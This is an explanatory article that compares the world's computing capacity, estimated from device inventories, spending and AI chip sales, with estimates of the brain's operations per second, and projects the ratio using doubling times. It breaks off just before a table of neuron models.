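# Comparing the world's computing power with the human brain, and projecting it by doubling times

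## The comparison and the arithmetic behind it

Forecasters of computing and artificial intelligence often express the computing power of the world's machines as a number of human brains. They add up how many operations per second all the machines of some class could perform and divide the total by an estimate of what one brain does. Often they then assume that capacity doubles at a fixed interval and project the number forward, usually to the middle of the century. The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs.

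A well-known comparison comes from an inventory of the world's information technology that Martin Hilbert of the University of Southern California and Priscila López of the Open University of Catalonia published in *Science* in February 2011. They estimated that all the general-purpose computers of 2007 (PCs, servers, game consoles, mobile phones and pocket calculators) could together carry out 6.4×10^18 instructions per second. To convey the scale, they wrote that this was "in the same ballpark area" as the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain per second, about 10^17.

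The remark spread quickly. Six days after publication, Leitl (2011), in *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, posted the paper's text to a mailing list on computer clusters, replying to a member who felt that a machine that tied with a human must be on a par with humans. Popular Science's headline, *All the Digital Data In the World Is Equivalent to One Human Brain*, went further than the paper, in which Hilbert and López compared instructions with nerve impulses and stored data with DNA.

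The 10^17 comes from a footnote that multiplies 100 billion neurons (10^11) by 1,000 connections per neuron (10^3) and a maximum of 1,000 firings per second (10^3). A power of ten such as 10^11 is a 1 followed by eleven zeros, so multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, and 11 + 3 + 3 = 17. Dividing means subtracting them, so 6.4×10^18 divided by 10^17 is 6.4×10^1, or 64. By these figures, the world's computers in 2007 were equivalent to 64 brains. The word "ballpark" therefore covers a difference of nearly two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), which is not absurd for quantities this uncertain.

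The remark also compares two maximums, which is fair up to a point, but the brain normally runs much further below its maximum than computers do. The computer figure is installed capacity, meaning what the machines could do if they all ran at full speed. When Hilbert and López allowed for the time people actually spent using them, they got between 5.8% and 9.1% of that capacity. The brain figure assumes that every neuron fires at its top rate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), puts the average rate at 0.1 to 1 impulses per second. Using one impulse per second in the footnote's calculation lowers the brain figure to 10^14, which makes the same computers equivalent to 64,000 brains.

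The answer also depends on which machines are counted. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) included graphics chips and the processors inside appliances, and put the total at about 2×10^20 instructions per second for 2007. General-purpose computers accounted for only 3% of that total. Even at the original figure of 10^17 impulses per second for one brain, the wider total equals about 2,000 brains.

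### Operations, and operations per second

An instruction is one step of a processor's program. It may add two numbers or fetch one from memory. Hilbert and López counted instructions because the available statistics used that unit. AI researchers mostly count floating-point operations instead. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form similar to scientific notation.

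FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP counts floating-point operations, an amount of work, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. In an example from Carlsmith, the image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify one picture. A person can recognise about ten pictures a second, so a computer running the network at that pace needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. A slower computer would do the same work on each picture but take longer.

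The brain comparison divides one rate by another, so time cancels out, and putting it back can give startling results. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. If a brain's work takes 10^15 FLOP/s, thirty years of it comes to about 10^24 FLOP, which machines with a combined 2×10^22 FLOP/s could perform in 50 seconds. The calculation doesn't show whether those 50 seconds would contain anything resembling thirty years of thought, which depends on the software.

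Neither instructions nor FLOP suit a brain especially well. In *Brain limits*, Merkle (1989) found neither the "mip" (a million instructions per second) nor the megaflop quite appropriate, and suggested counting operations at synapses, the junctions between neurons. Converting a count of nerve impulses into FLOP/s requires choosing how many arithmetic operations represent one impulse. Hilbert and López were offering a sense of scale and did not convert, so in effect they treated one impulse as one instruction.

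### The formula

Let B stand for the brain estimate: the FLOP/s that would suffice to match one human brain's abilities. The number of brain-equivalents at a time t is then

N(t) = C0 × 2^((t − t0)/T) / B

C0 is the total peak capacity, in FLOP/s, of all machines in a stated class at the starting date t0, whether they are busy or idle. T is the doubling time, assuming capacity grows at a constant percentage rate. The fraction (t − t0)/T is the number of doublings between the two dates, and 2 raised to that number is the growth factor. Dividing by B converts FLOP/s into brain-equivalents, so N is a ratio of capacities rather than a number of minds.

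Hilbert and López's figures can be used to test the formula, with instructions in place of FLOP. They estimated general-purpose capacity at 2.9×10^17 instructions per second in 2000, with a doubling time of eighteen months. Seven years is 4.67 doublings, a factor of about 25, so the formula gives 7.4×10^18 for 2007, or 74 brains at 10^17 each. Their inventory for that year gives 6.4×10^18, or 64 brains. The fit is decent, but it doesn't show that the formula can predict, because they calculated the doubling time from a period that includes those seven years.

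Capacity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. A doubling time of two years gives 2^0.5 = 1.41, or growth of 41% a year. A doubling time of nine months gives 2^(1/0.75) = 2.52, or growth of 152% a year. The doubling time in years equals the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For growth of 58% a year, the factor is 1.58 and the doubling time is 0.301/0.199, or about a year and a half.

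| Doubling time | Yearly growth factor | Growth over ten years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2.52 | about 10,000 times | 2.5 years |
| 18 months | 1.59 | about 100 times | 5.0 years |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 32 times | 6.6 years |
| 2.5 years | 1.32 | 16 times | 8.3 years |

The nine-month row matches an observed trend in AI chip sales. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these sales, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Total capacity may grow at a different rate. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over any fixed period, so the top two rows of the table are far apart after only ten years.

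Smaller differences also compound. The 2011 paper's summary gives growth in general-purpose computing as 58% a year, but that is the rate per head of population. Hilbert and López give the growth rate of the total as 61% in their follow-up. Over the 21 years from 1986 to 2007, growth of 58% a year multiplies capacity by about 15,000, and growth of 61% multiplies it by about 22,000.

Often the forecaster wants a date instead of a number of brains, and rearranges the formula:

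t = t0 + T × log2(N × B / C0)

Here log2 of a number is the count of doublings needed to reach it from 1, so log2 of 64 is 6. Six doublings of eighteen months each take nine years, so by Hilbert and López's reckoning, the world's general-purpose computers passed a single brain in about 1998.

The rearranged form also shows how an error in B changes the date. If the true brain estimate is ten times what the forecaster assumed, the date is 3.3 doubling times later, as shown in the last column of the table. That delay is two and a half years if capacity doubles every nine months, and more than six and a half if it doubles every two years. A forecaster who expects fast growth can therefore tolerate a rougher brain estimate, at least for predicting dates, than one who expects slow growth.

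### The reference case

The worked examples from here on share three values: aggregate computing power of 2×10^22 FLOP/s in mid-2026, a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, and a world population of 8.2 billion. Dividing the computing power by the brain estimate gives

2×10^22 / 10^15 = 2×10^7

or 20 million brain-equivalents. There are 410 people for each of them, so on these figures the machines amount to about 1/400 of humanity.

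The figure for the world's AI computing power, around 20 million H100-equivalents, comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100's marketed rating as about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Dividing by 16, for 16-bit arithmetic, gives about 990 trillion operations per second, or nearly 10^15 FLOP/s.

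In the reference case, an H100's speed happens to equal the brain estimate, B, so the number of brain-equivalents equals the number of H100-equivalents. This makes mental arithmetic easier, but it can mislead readers into picturing each chip as a brain. The match is a coincidence between two round numbers, and it disappears under a different convention. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak 8-bit operations, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Counting the same hardware in 8-bit operations, with B unchanged, therefore doubles the number of brain-equivalents to 40 million.

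The brain estimate comes from Carlsmith, who thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. At 10^21, the 20 million brain-equivalents shrink to 20. "Brain-equivalent" is a convenient label for an amount of computing power estimated to be sufficient, though a smaller amount might also do. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge will need when the only example is an old steel bridge. A builder can work out a number of bricks that would be enough, but can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is *equivalent* to until someone explains in what respect.

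In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) reaches a similar ratio without counting chips. Sharma starts with the electricity that data centres use, subtracts cooling and other overheads, guesses the share that goes to AI, and multiplies by the number of operations machines perform per joule. For 2024 this gives between 1.8×10^21 and 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s. Sharma's central brain estimate is 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the reference value, so the result is between 180,000 and 1.1 million brain-equivalents. With that brain estimate, the reference case would give 2 million.

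### Two separate questions

People arguing about such figures tend to conflate the question of whether the ratio means anything with the question of whether anyone can project its growth.

The brain estimate, B, and the doubling time, T, are separate terms in the formula. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a factor of ten, N rises in a straight line if the doubling time is constant. Changing B moves the whole line up or down, while changing T changes its slope. A perfect brain estimate would therefore give no reason to expect the next doubling. Even if the doublings continued regularly for decades, hardware counted as one brain-equivalent might still be unable to do what a brain does.

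Sharma uses the brain as a comparison because figures like 10^22 are hard to grasp, calling it "a rough yardstick rather than a claim about minds". Carlsmith goes further, arguing that because the brain can already perform the tasks in question, studying what it does gives evidence about how much hardware would be enough. The basic objection is that hardware needs software, which may be very hard to create. Carlsmith grants this, and notes that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made the classic forecasts of this kind, also recognised the problem and offered further arguments to address it.

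The growth projection depends on whether the doubling time T stays constant, and lately it has not. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and about two and a half times a year since 2024. A doubling time fitted to 2023 alone would have been less than five months.

Hilbert discussed both the meaning of the ratio and the growth of computing power in a Scientific American interview, *Down in the Data Dumps*. He did not think computers and people were the same thing, and did not want to imply that a machine with as many instructions per second as a brain would be as intelligent. He suggested that by the end of the century all the world's computers combined might match the nerve impulses of all human brains combined. His own numbers imply a much earlier date. Going from 64 brains in 2007 to that year's world population of roughly 6.7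 billion takes 26.6 doublings, which would be complete in 2047 at eighteen months each.
Reaching that level in 2100 instead would require an average doubling time of three and a half years. Hilbert may have expected a slowdown, or he may only have been allowing a margin for error. When the magazine asked about the measured rates, he was confident of extending them to the present and "the couple of years to come".

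## How the world's computing power is counted

Nobody keeps a register of the world's computers, so the starting total C0 is always an estimate. Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices by their speed. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, divided the world's spending on hardware by its price. Epoch AI adds up the AI chips that five companies have sold. These methods count different machines, and the machines a method leaves out can have more total computing power than those it includes.

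### Counting devices

Hilbert and López's inventory covered 60 technologies for communicating, storing and computing information between 1986 and 2007. To measure computing power, they needed the number of devices of each type in the world and the instructions per second a typical one could perform. They divided the devices into two groups. General-purpose computers, such as PCs and phones, run whatever program the owner chooses. Application-specific devices do a fixed job, like the graphics chip that draws a computer's screen or the processor that runs a washing machine.

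Together the two groups could perform 7.3×10^14 instructions per second in 1986, 1.8×10^18 in 2000 and 1.96×10^20 in 2007. This combined total was about six times the figure for general-purpose computers alone in 2000 and about thirty times in 2007, so by then the choice of which machines to include affected the total far more than any error in counting PCs.

A count could reasonably leave out washing machines, because their processors can only run the machine and so can't do what a brain does. But in 2000 most people would have said that graphics chips could only draw images. Researchers later found that the arithmetic for drawing images also suits neural networks, and Nvidia, which built its business on graphics, now accounts for over 60% of the capacity in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*.

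### Dividing spending by price

Hilbert and López's figures end in 2007. In February 2014 the researcher Vipul Naik extended them and estimated that all the world's computers, running at full capacity, could perform between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* (February 2016) rejects that range because the hardware would have cost too much. The cheapest hardware at the time was graphics chips, at about $3 per gigaFLOP/s (10^9 FLOP/s), or $1 a year over a three-year life. At that price, maintaining 10^22 FLOP/s would have cost $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output, and the top of Naik's range would have cost a hundred times as much.

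AI Impacts then used the same price, $3 per gigaFLOP/s, to make its own estimate. It put world hardware spending in 2015 at between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion, which would buy between 10^20 and 5×10^20 FLOP/s. It assumed that hardware lasts three years, so it multiplied by three to include purchases from the previous two years and got 3×10^20 to 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s.

All of these inputs are rough. The spending range is so wide because the market figures differ greatly. The data company Statista gave $418 billion for 2012 and $987 billion for 2013. The price assumes that buyers mostly chose the cheapest arithmetic available, but few people buy a laptop on that basis. Multiplying by three assumes that people bought the same capacity every year. If they had bought twice as much each year as the year before, the right multiplier would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4, or 1.75. AI Impacts points out the odd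 result that assuming faster hardware growth lowers the estimate of how much hardware exists.

For reasons like these, AI Impacts thought its estimate was too high, though probably by less than a factor of four, and lowered the bottom of its range to 7.5×10^19 FLOP/s. But Hilbert and López had found 2×10^20 for 2007, and the world's computing power had presumably not fallen since, so AI Impacts raised the bottom to that figure. The final range for the end of 2015 was 2×10^20 to 1.5×10^21 FLOP/s. This range can't independently confirm the 2007 inventory, because its lower end comes from that inventory.

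The range also implies that capacity grew by at most 25% a year after 2007, far more slowly than before, which surprised AI Impacts. It has since added a warning at the top of the page that the estimate is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. The cost check holds up better than the estimate, because any claimed total implies an amount of spending that the world economy must be able to afford.

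### Adding up chip sales

Epoch AI counts far fewer kinds of machine, but more carefully. Its database covers the specialised AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and a year or two later for the others. These companies rarely publish the number of chips they sell, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales from what each one does disclose.

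Nvidia reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. According to its documentation, Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. The best-documented case in the database is the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's model estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. Rounding may explain part of the gap.

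Google's chips, called TPUs, take more steps to count. Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which had $12.2 billion of AI revenue in its 2024 fiscal year and attributed 65% to 70% of its AI revenue to custom processors. That comes to $8 billion to $8.5 billion, and subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, another customer, gives Google's share. Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip, so Epoch AI estimates the price by adding a profit margin of around 60% of the selling price to the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging.

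Two data-centre campuses hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which You and colleagues judge to be roughly half of all those in existence, so they estimate a total of 2.5 million. For Huawei they rely on outside analysts, who disagree. The US Commerce Department put production in 2025 at 200,000 chips, while Epoch AI settled on about 800,000.

Epoch AI then converts all these chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's H20, which the company slowed down to comply with US limits on exports to China, counts as 0.15, so the 325,000 H20s it sold in the last quarter of 2024 add up to fewer than 49,000 H100-equivalents.

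The upper end of most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals is about twice the lower end, and Nvidia's intervals are the narrowest. For that same quarter, the interval is 580,000 to 797,000 chips for Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, and 184,000 to 443,000 for Google's TPU v5e.

### From 20 million chips to 2×10^22 FLOP/s

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database was released in January 2026. The H100 was already becoming a dated unit, since the chip accounted for under a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

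In May 2026 Epoch AI gave a total of around 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025. The corresponding total for the end of September was about 16 million. The May figure is a third higher than the January one, but the difference is probably only about one quarter's sales, even though the two were published four months apart.

The reference case multiplies the May figure by the H100's 16-bit speed:

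2×10^7 × 9.9×10^14 = 1.98×10^22

or about 2×10^22 FLOP/s. Since Epoch AI weighs chips by their 8-bit speed, the multiplication assumes that other chips also run about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. Most do, so this introduces little error.

The date adds further uncertainty. A total for the end of 2025 can serve as an estimate of the machines operating in mid-2026 if delivery and installation take two quarters, but it is too low as a count of chips sold by then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 large sites represented about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27% of deployed AI computing power. Dividing 12 million by 0.27 gives a total of about 44 million, which may be an overestimate because some of the sites were still under construction. If the stock kept growing at its 2025 rate, which was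 a tripling per year, it would have reached about 35 million by mid-2026.

More recent deliveries also suggest a higher total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 alone equaled 2 million H100s, a tenth of everything the five companies had sold by the end of 2025. Counting all chips sold by mid-2026, whether or not they were running, would roughly double the reference case, to around 40 million brain-equivalents.

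Two checks suggest that the figure of 20 million is the right order of magnitude. At $25,000 each, 20 million H100s would cost $500 billion, spread over several years. That is about half a percent of one year's world output, which easily passes AI Impacts' test. If the stock tripled during 2025, it was about 7×10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2024, which is within the range Sharma estimated for that year from electricity use, 1.8×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s.

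The table sets the inventories side by side, with one instruction treated as one floating-point operation and a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s throughout.

| Inventory | Date | Machines included | Total per second | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert and López, general-purpose | 2007 | PCs, servers, consoles, phones, calculators | 6.4×10^18 | 6,400 |
| Hilbert and López, combined | 2007 | The same, plus graphics chips and processors in appliances | 2×10^20 | 200,000 |
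| AI Impacts | End of 2015 | Computing hardware of all kinds | 2×10^20 to 1.5×10^21 | 200,000 to 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | AI chips from five companies | 2×10^22 | 20 million |

The totals in the table cover different sets of machines, so they don't show how fast computing capacity grew. The 2007 total includes the processors in washing machines, while the 2025 total leaves out every PC and phone. The second is a hundred times the first, which implies growth of 29% a year over eighteen years, but no actual set of machines grew at that rate.

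### One chip, many ratings

Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at anything from 6.7×10^13 to 4×10^15 FLOP/s. The rating depends on the length of the numbers it is working with and on whether it can skip zeros. The choice of rating alone can change the number of brain-equivalents by a factor of sixty:

| Arithmetic | One H100, peak FLOP/s | 20 million H100s, in brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
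| 64-bit | 6.7×10^13 | 1.3 million |
| 16-bit | 9.9×10^14 | 20 million |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 2.0×10^15 | 40 million |
| 8-bit | 2.0×10^15 | 40 million |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.0×10^15 | 80 million |

Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a machine uses to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number roughly one. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Shorter numbers also take less time to fetch from memory.

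The precision needed depends on the work. A physics simulation may accumulate rounding errors over millions of steps, so it often needs 64 bits. Neural networks can work with much lower precision. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed for its comparisons because its understanding is that the major AI labs now widely use 8-bit formats to train and run models. The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the Top500 list, uses 64-bit arithmetic, so adding its totals to Epoch AI's would be a mistake.

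Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. If at least two numbers in every group of four in a network are zero, the H100 can do half the multiplications. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the rating. Most networks don't have this pattern unless someone imposes it, so the lower rating, called dense, is the sensible one to use for a total. The reference case uses the dense 16-bit figure. If it had used the largest number in Nvidia's specifications, the same hardware would have come to 80 million brain-equivalents.

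Other chips have similarly ambiguous ratings, sometimes even within one number format. Published 16-bit ratings for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 trillion to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant. Epoch AI handled this by drawing values at random from the range and looking at the spread of the results.

### Peak and sustained speed

All these ratings are peak speeds. Manufacturers calculate them by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per clock tick by the number of ticks per second. A chip reaches its peak speed only if every circuit has data ready at every tick, and in practice many circuits are idle until their data arrives.

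Engineers measure the shortfall when they train large models. They divide the number of FLOP the training mathematically requires by the number the chips could have done in the same time at peak speed. Google reported 46% for PaLM, a language model it trained in 2022. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024, on as many as 16,000 H100s. These projects were carefully tuned, so their figures are closer to the best case than to the average. If the whole reference stock ran at 40% of peak, it would deliver 8×10^21 FLOP/s, or 8 million brain-equivalents.

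Those percentages apply only while the chips are at work. The 5.8% to 9.1% that Hilbert and López found for general-purpose computers reflects how many hours people used them. Overall utilisation, the share of peak capacity that real work uses, is the product of the two kinds of percentage. For example, a chip that is busy 70% of the time and runs at 40% of its peak speed while busy delivers 28% of its peak capacity.

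### Memory and the links between chips

For some work, speed depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the speed of arithmetic hardly matters. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) occupies 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which just fits in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip reads every parameter from memory and performs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. The H100 can read about 3.35×10^12 bytes per second, so it can read all the parameters at most 48 times a second. That takes 6.7×10^12 FLOP/s, about a third of one percent of the chip's 8-bit peak.

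Companies that run models avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. But the chip also has to keep a record of each conversation in memory, and long conversations soon fill that memory. This is a particular problem for agents, AI systems that work through long tasks step by step, because their records grow with every step. If a model is too big for one chip, several chips have to share it and exchange intermediate results, so the speed of the links between them also limits how fast the model runs.

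A count in FLOP/s can be very misleading, as the H20 shows. It counts as 0.15 of an H100, but it has more memory and reads it faster, at about 4×10^12 bytes per second. In the example above, it could produce 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory (141 gigabytes), and Epoch AI counts the two as equal in its total.

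In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, a measure intended to address this. Inference means running a trained model, as opposed to training it. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips on inference by considering memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the reason for this approach is that inference can improve much more than raw speed suggests.

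Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with the data on chip sales and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the running of agents, grew 4.6 times in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The average unit of 8-bit capacity therefore became 77% better at running agents (4.6 / 2.6 ≈ 1.77), an improvement that a forecast based only on FLOP/s would have missed.

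The growth rate of 4.6 applies to one kind of work, not to computing power in general, because a stock of chips can improve faster at running agents than at simulating the weather. Even for inference, the best chip depends on the size of the model, the length of the text and the number of users served at once. Arithmetic speed is a better guide for training than for inference, because training reuses each number many times after fetching it. Epoch AI still considers operations per second the most useful measure of an AI chip, but warns that real performance can diverge from it.

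### What sales figures leave out

A running total of sales includes chips that have since failed or been scrapped, and Epoch AI does not subtract them. It reasons that the stock has grown so fast that old chips hardly matter, and its data support this. The quarterly estimates in its table for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had discarded all those chips by the end of 2025, the total of 20 million would have fallen by only 8%.

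Fast growth makes chips that are not yet running a larger share of the total, because so many were bought recently. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025 if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, and 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it was down to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers to a company that builds servers, well before the finished machine reaches a data centre. Sales figures also don't measure how often installed chips sit idle.

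Epoch AI's database leaves out Nvidia's gaming chips, although some AI researchers use them, and Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars. It also leaves out AI chips from smaller designers, and all PCs and phones.

The computing power that phones and PCs might add can be estimated roughly. If there are 5 billion smartphones and 1.5 billion PCs, averaging 10^12 FLOP/s each, mostly from their graphics processors, they would together have 6.5×10^21 FLOP/s, about a third of the reference case. The average is a guess, and if it is wrong by a factor of three in either direction, phones and PCs could have as little as a tenth of the AI chips' computing power or about as much as the AI chips.

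Leaving phones out is sensible in a forecast about AI. Phones connect to one another thousands of times more slowly than chips in a data centre, which makes them nearly useless for training a large model together, and their owners need the battery for other uses. Leaving them out is harder to justify in a claim about "all the world's computers", because a total of AI chips from five companies doesn't measure that.

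## How the brain's processing is expressed in operations per second

Once a forecaster has chosen which machines to count and which number format to use, the world's computing power is uncertain by a factor of perhaps two or three. The brain estimate, B, is far less certain. Published figures for one human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s. The researchers mostly agree about the anatomy but disagree about how much of it a computer would have to imitate.

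### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which most estimators round to 100 billion, and roughly as many other cells. A neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon ends in many small branches, each of which meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite. The junction, called a synapse, has a gap of about 20 nanometres between the two cells.

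A neuron keeps different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside its membrane, which produces a small voltage. If the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, is the nerve impulse that Hilbert and López counted. It travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can release chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross the gap to the next neuron and open channels in it, raising or lowering its voltage, which makes it more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and many neuroscientists regard those changes as the core of learning.

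An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has between 10^14 and 10^15. Most estimates start from the number of times per second that a spike arrives at a synapse somewhere in the brain.

### Why a brain has no FLOP/s rating

Nvidia can rate a chip because its engineers designed it to do a known number of multiplications and additions per clock tick. A neuron has no clock and doesn't multiply stored numbers. A programmer could represent the arrival of a spike as a single addition or follow every charged atom that moves, and the second program would need vastly more computing. Sharma attributes the range around the central estimate, 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, to how much of the brain's activity one counts. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end, and adding the processing inside dendrites and the brain's slower chemistry raises the figure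 by orders of magnitude.

In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith estimates how much computing would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. Only the inputs and outputs matter, so the machine need not be conscious or work as a brain does. He assumes the machine has suitable software and all the memory and communication it can use.

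He doesn't think neuroscience can settle the matter yet. Biologists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscientists' standard methods on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter anything. The methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

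Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and warns that those he reached may have leaned towards low figures. He considered four ways of making the estimate, which he calls the mechanistic, functional, limit and communication methods.

### The mechanistic method

The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, is to add up the computation needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends, so a program that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. For the synapses, the calculation is

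synapses × spikes per second at each × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith's lowest inputs are 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, which multiply to 10^13 FLOP/s. His highest are 10^15, 1 and 100, which multiply to 10^17 FLOP/s. The middle values on a logarithmic scale are 3.2×10^14, 0.32 and 10, which multiply to 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain estimate in the reference case.

The table varies one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

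| Input varied | Range | Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents in the reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 3.2×10^14 to 3.2×10^15 | 63 million to 6.3 million |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 to 1 | 3.2×10^14 to 3.2×10^15 | 63 million to 6.3 million |
| FLOP per spike | 1 to 100 | 10^14 to 10^16 | 200 million to 2 million |

The number of FLOP per spike affects the result most, and it is the only input that nobody can measure, because it depends on how much of what happens at a synapse matters to the brain's abilities. Better microscopes and electrodes could narrow the ranges for the other two inputs.

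The case for one FLOP is that an arriving spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight, which a program can represent as an addition. One study found that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. If so, that is a reason to count the world's chips by their 8-bit speed, which doubles the reference case to 40 million brain-equivalents.

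The case for a higher number is that a spike's effect takes time to rise and fade. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model that response over 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this and leaves some room for anything else Carlsmith may have missed.

Electrodes in living animals usually record neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times per second, but they tend to pick up the busiest cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all. In 2003, Peter Lennie used the brain's energy supply to calculate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the human cortex. He found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith relies mostly on this energy argument. Many older estimates assumed rates of around 100 per second, which now looks far too high.

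Some recent estimates are even higher. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike, about one for each synapse, and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. The result is 86 petaFLOP/s (8.6×10^16) to 1.72 exaFLOP/s (1.72×10^18). But those spike rates are the fastest a neuron could fire, given the pause it needs after each spike. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same multiplication gives 8.6×10^12 to 8.6×10^14 FLOP/s. The disagreement is therefore about firing rates rather than how neurons compute. Ma and Guo estimate a peak that no brain could sustain, while Carlsmith estimates an average.

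A less visible choice, whether to count operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving, affects the estimate more than any of the three inputs. Carlsmith counts none, but many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, typically a thousand times a second. That makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. Switching to this convention multiplies the estimate by 1,000 to 10,000. Carlsmith regards the wasted updates as an engineering problem, since the brain's abilities don't seem to depend on them. He may well be right, but this assumption accounts for most of the gap between his figures and those of the people who run brain simulations.

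### The decision to fire

Synapses account for only part of the operations. Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but a program that performs no operations at a quiet synapse must still check each neuron many times a second to see whether it fires. These frequent checks make up for the smaller number of neurons.

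Neuroscientists have many models of this decision. The table shows how much computation some of them would need for 10^11 neurons, rounded to powers of ten. The amounts per step are Carlsmith's estimates or ones he took from Eugene Izhikevich, who compared such models in 2004.

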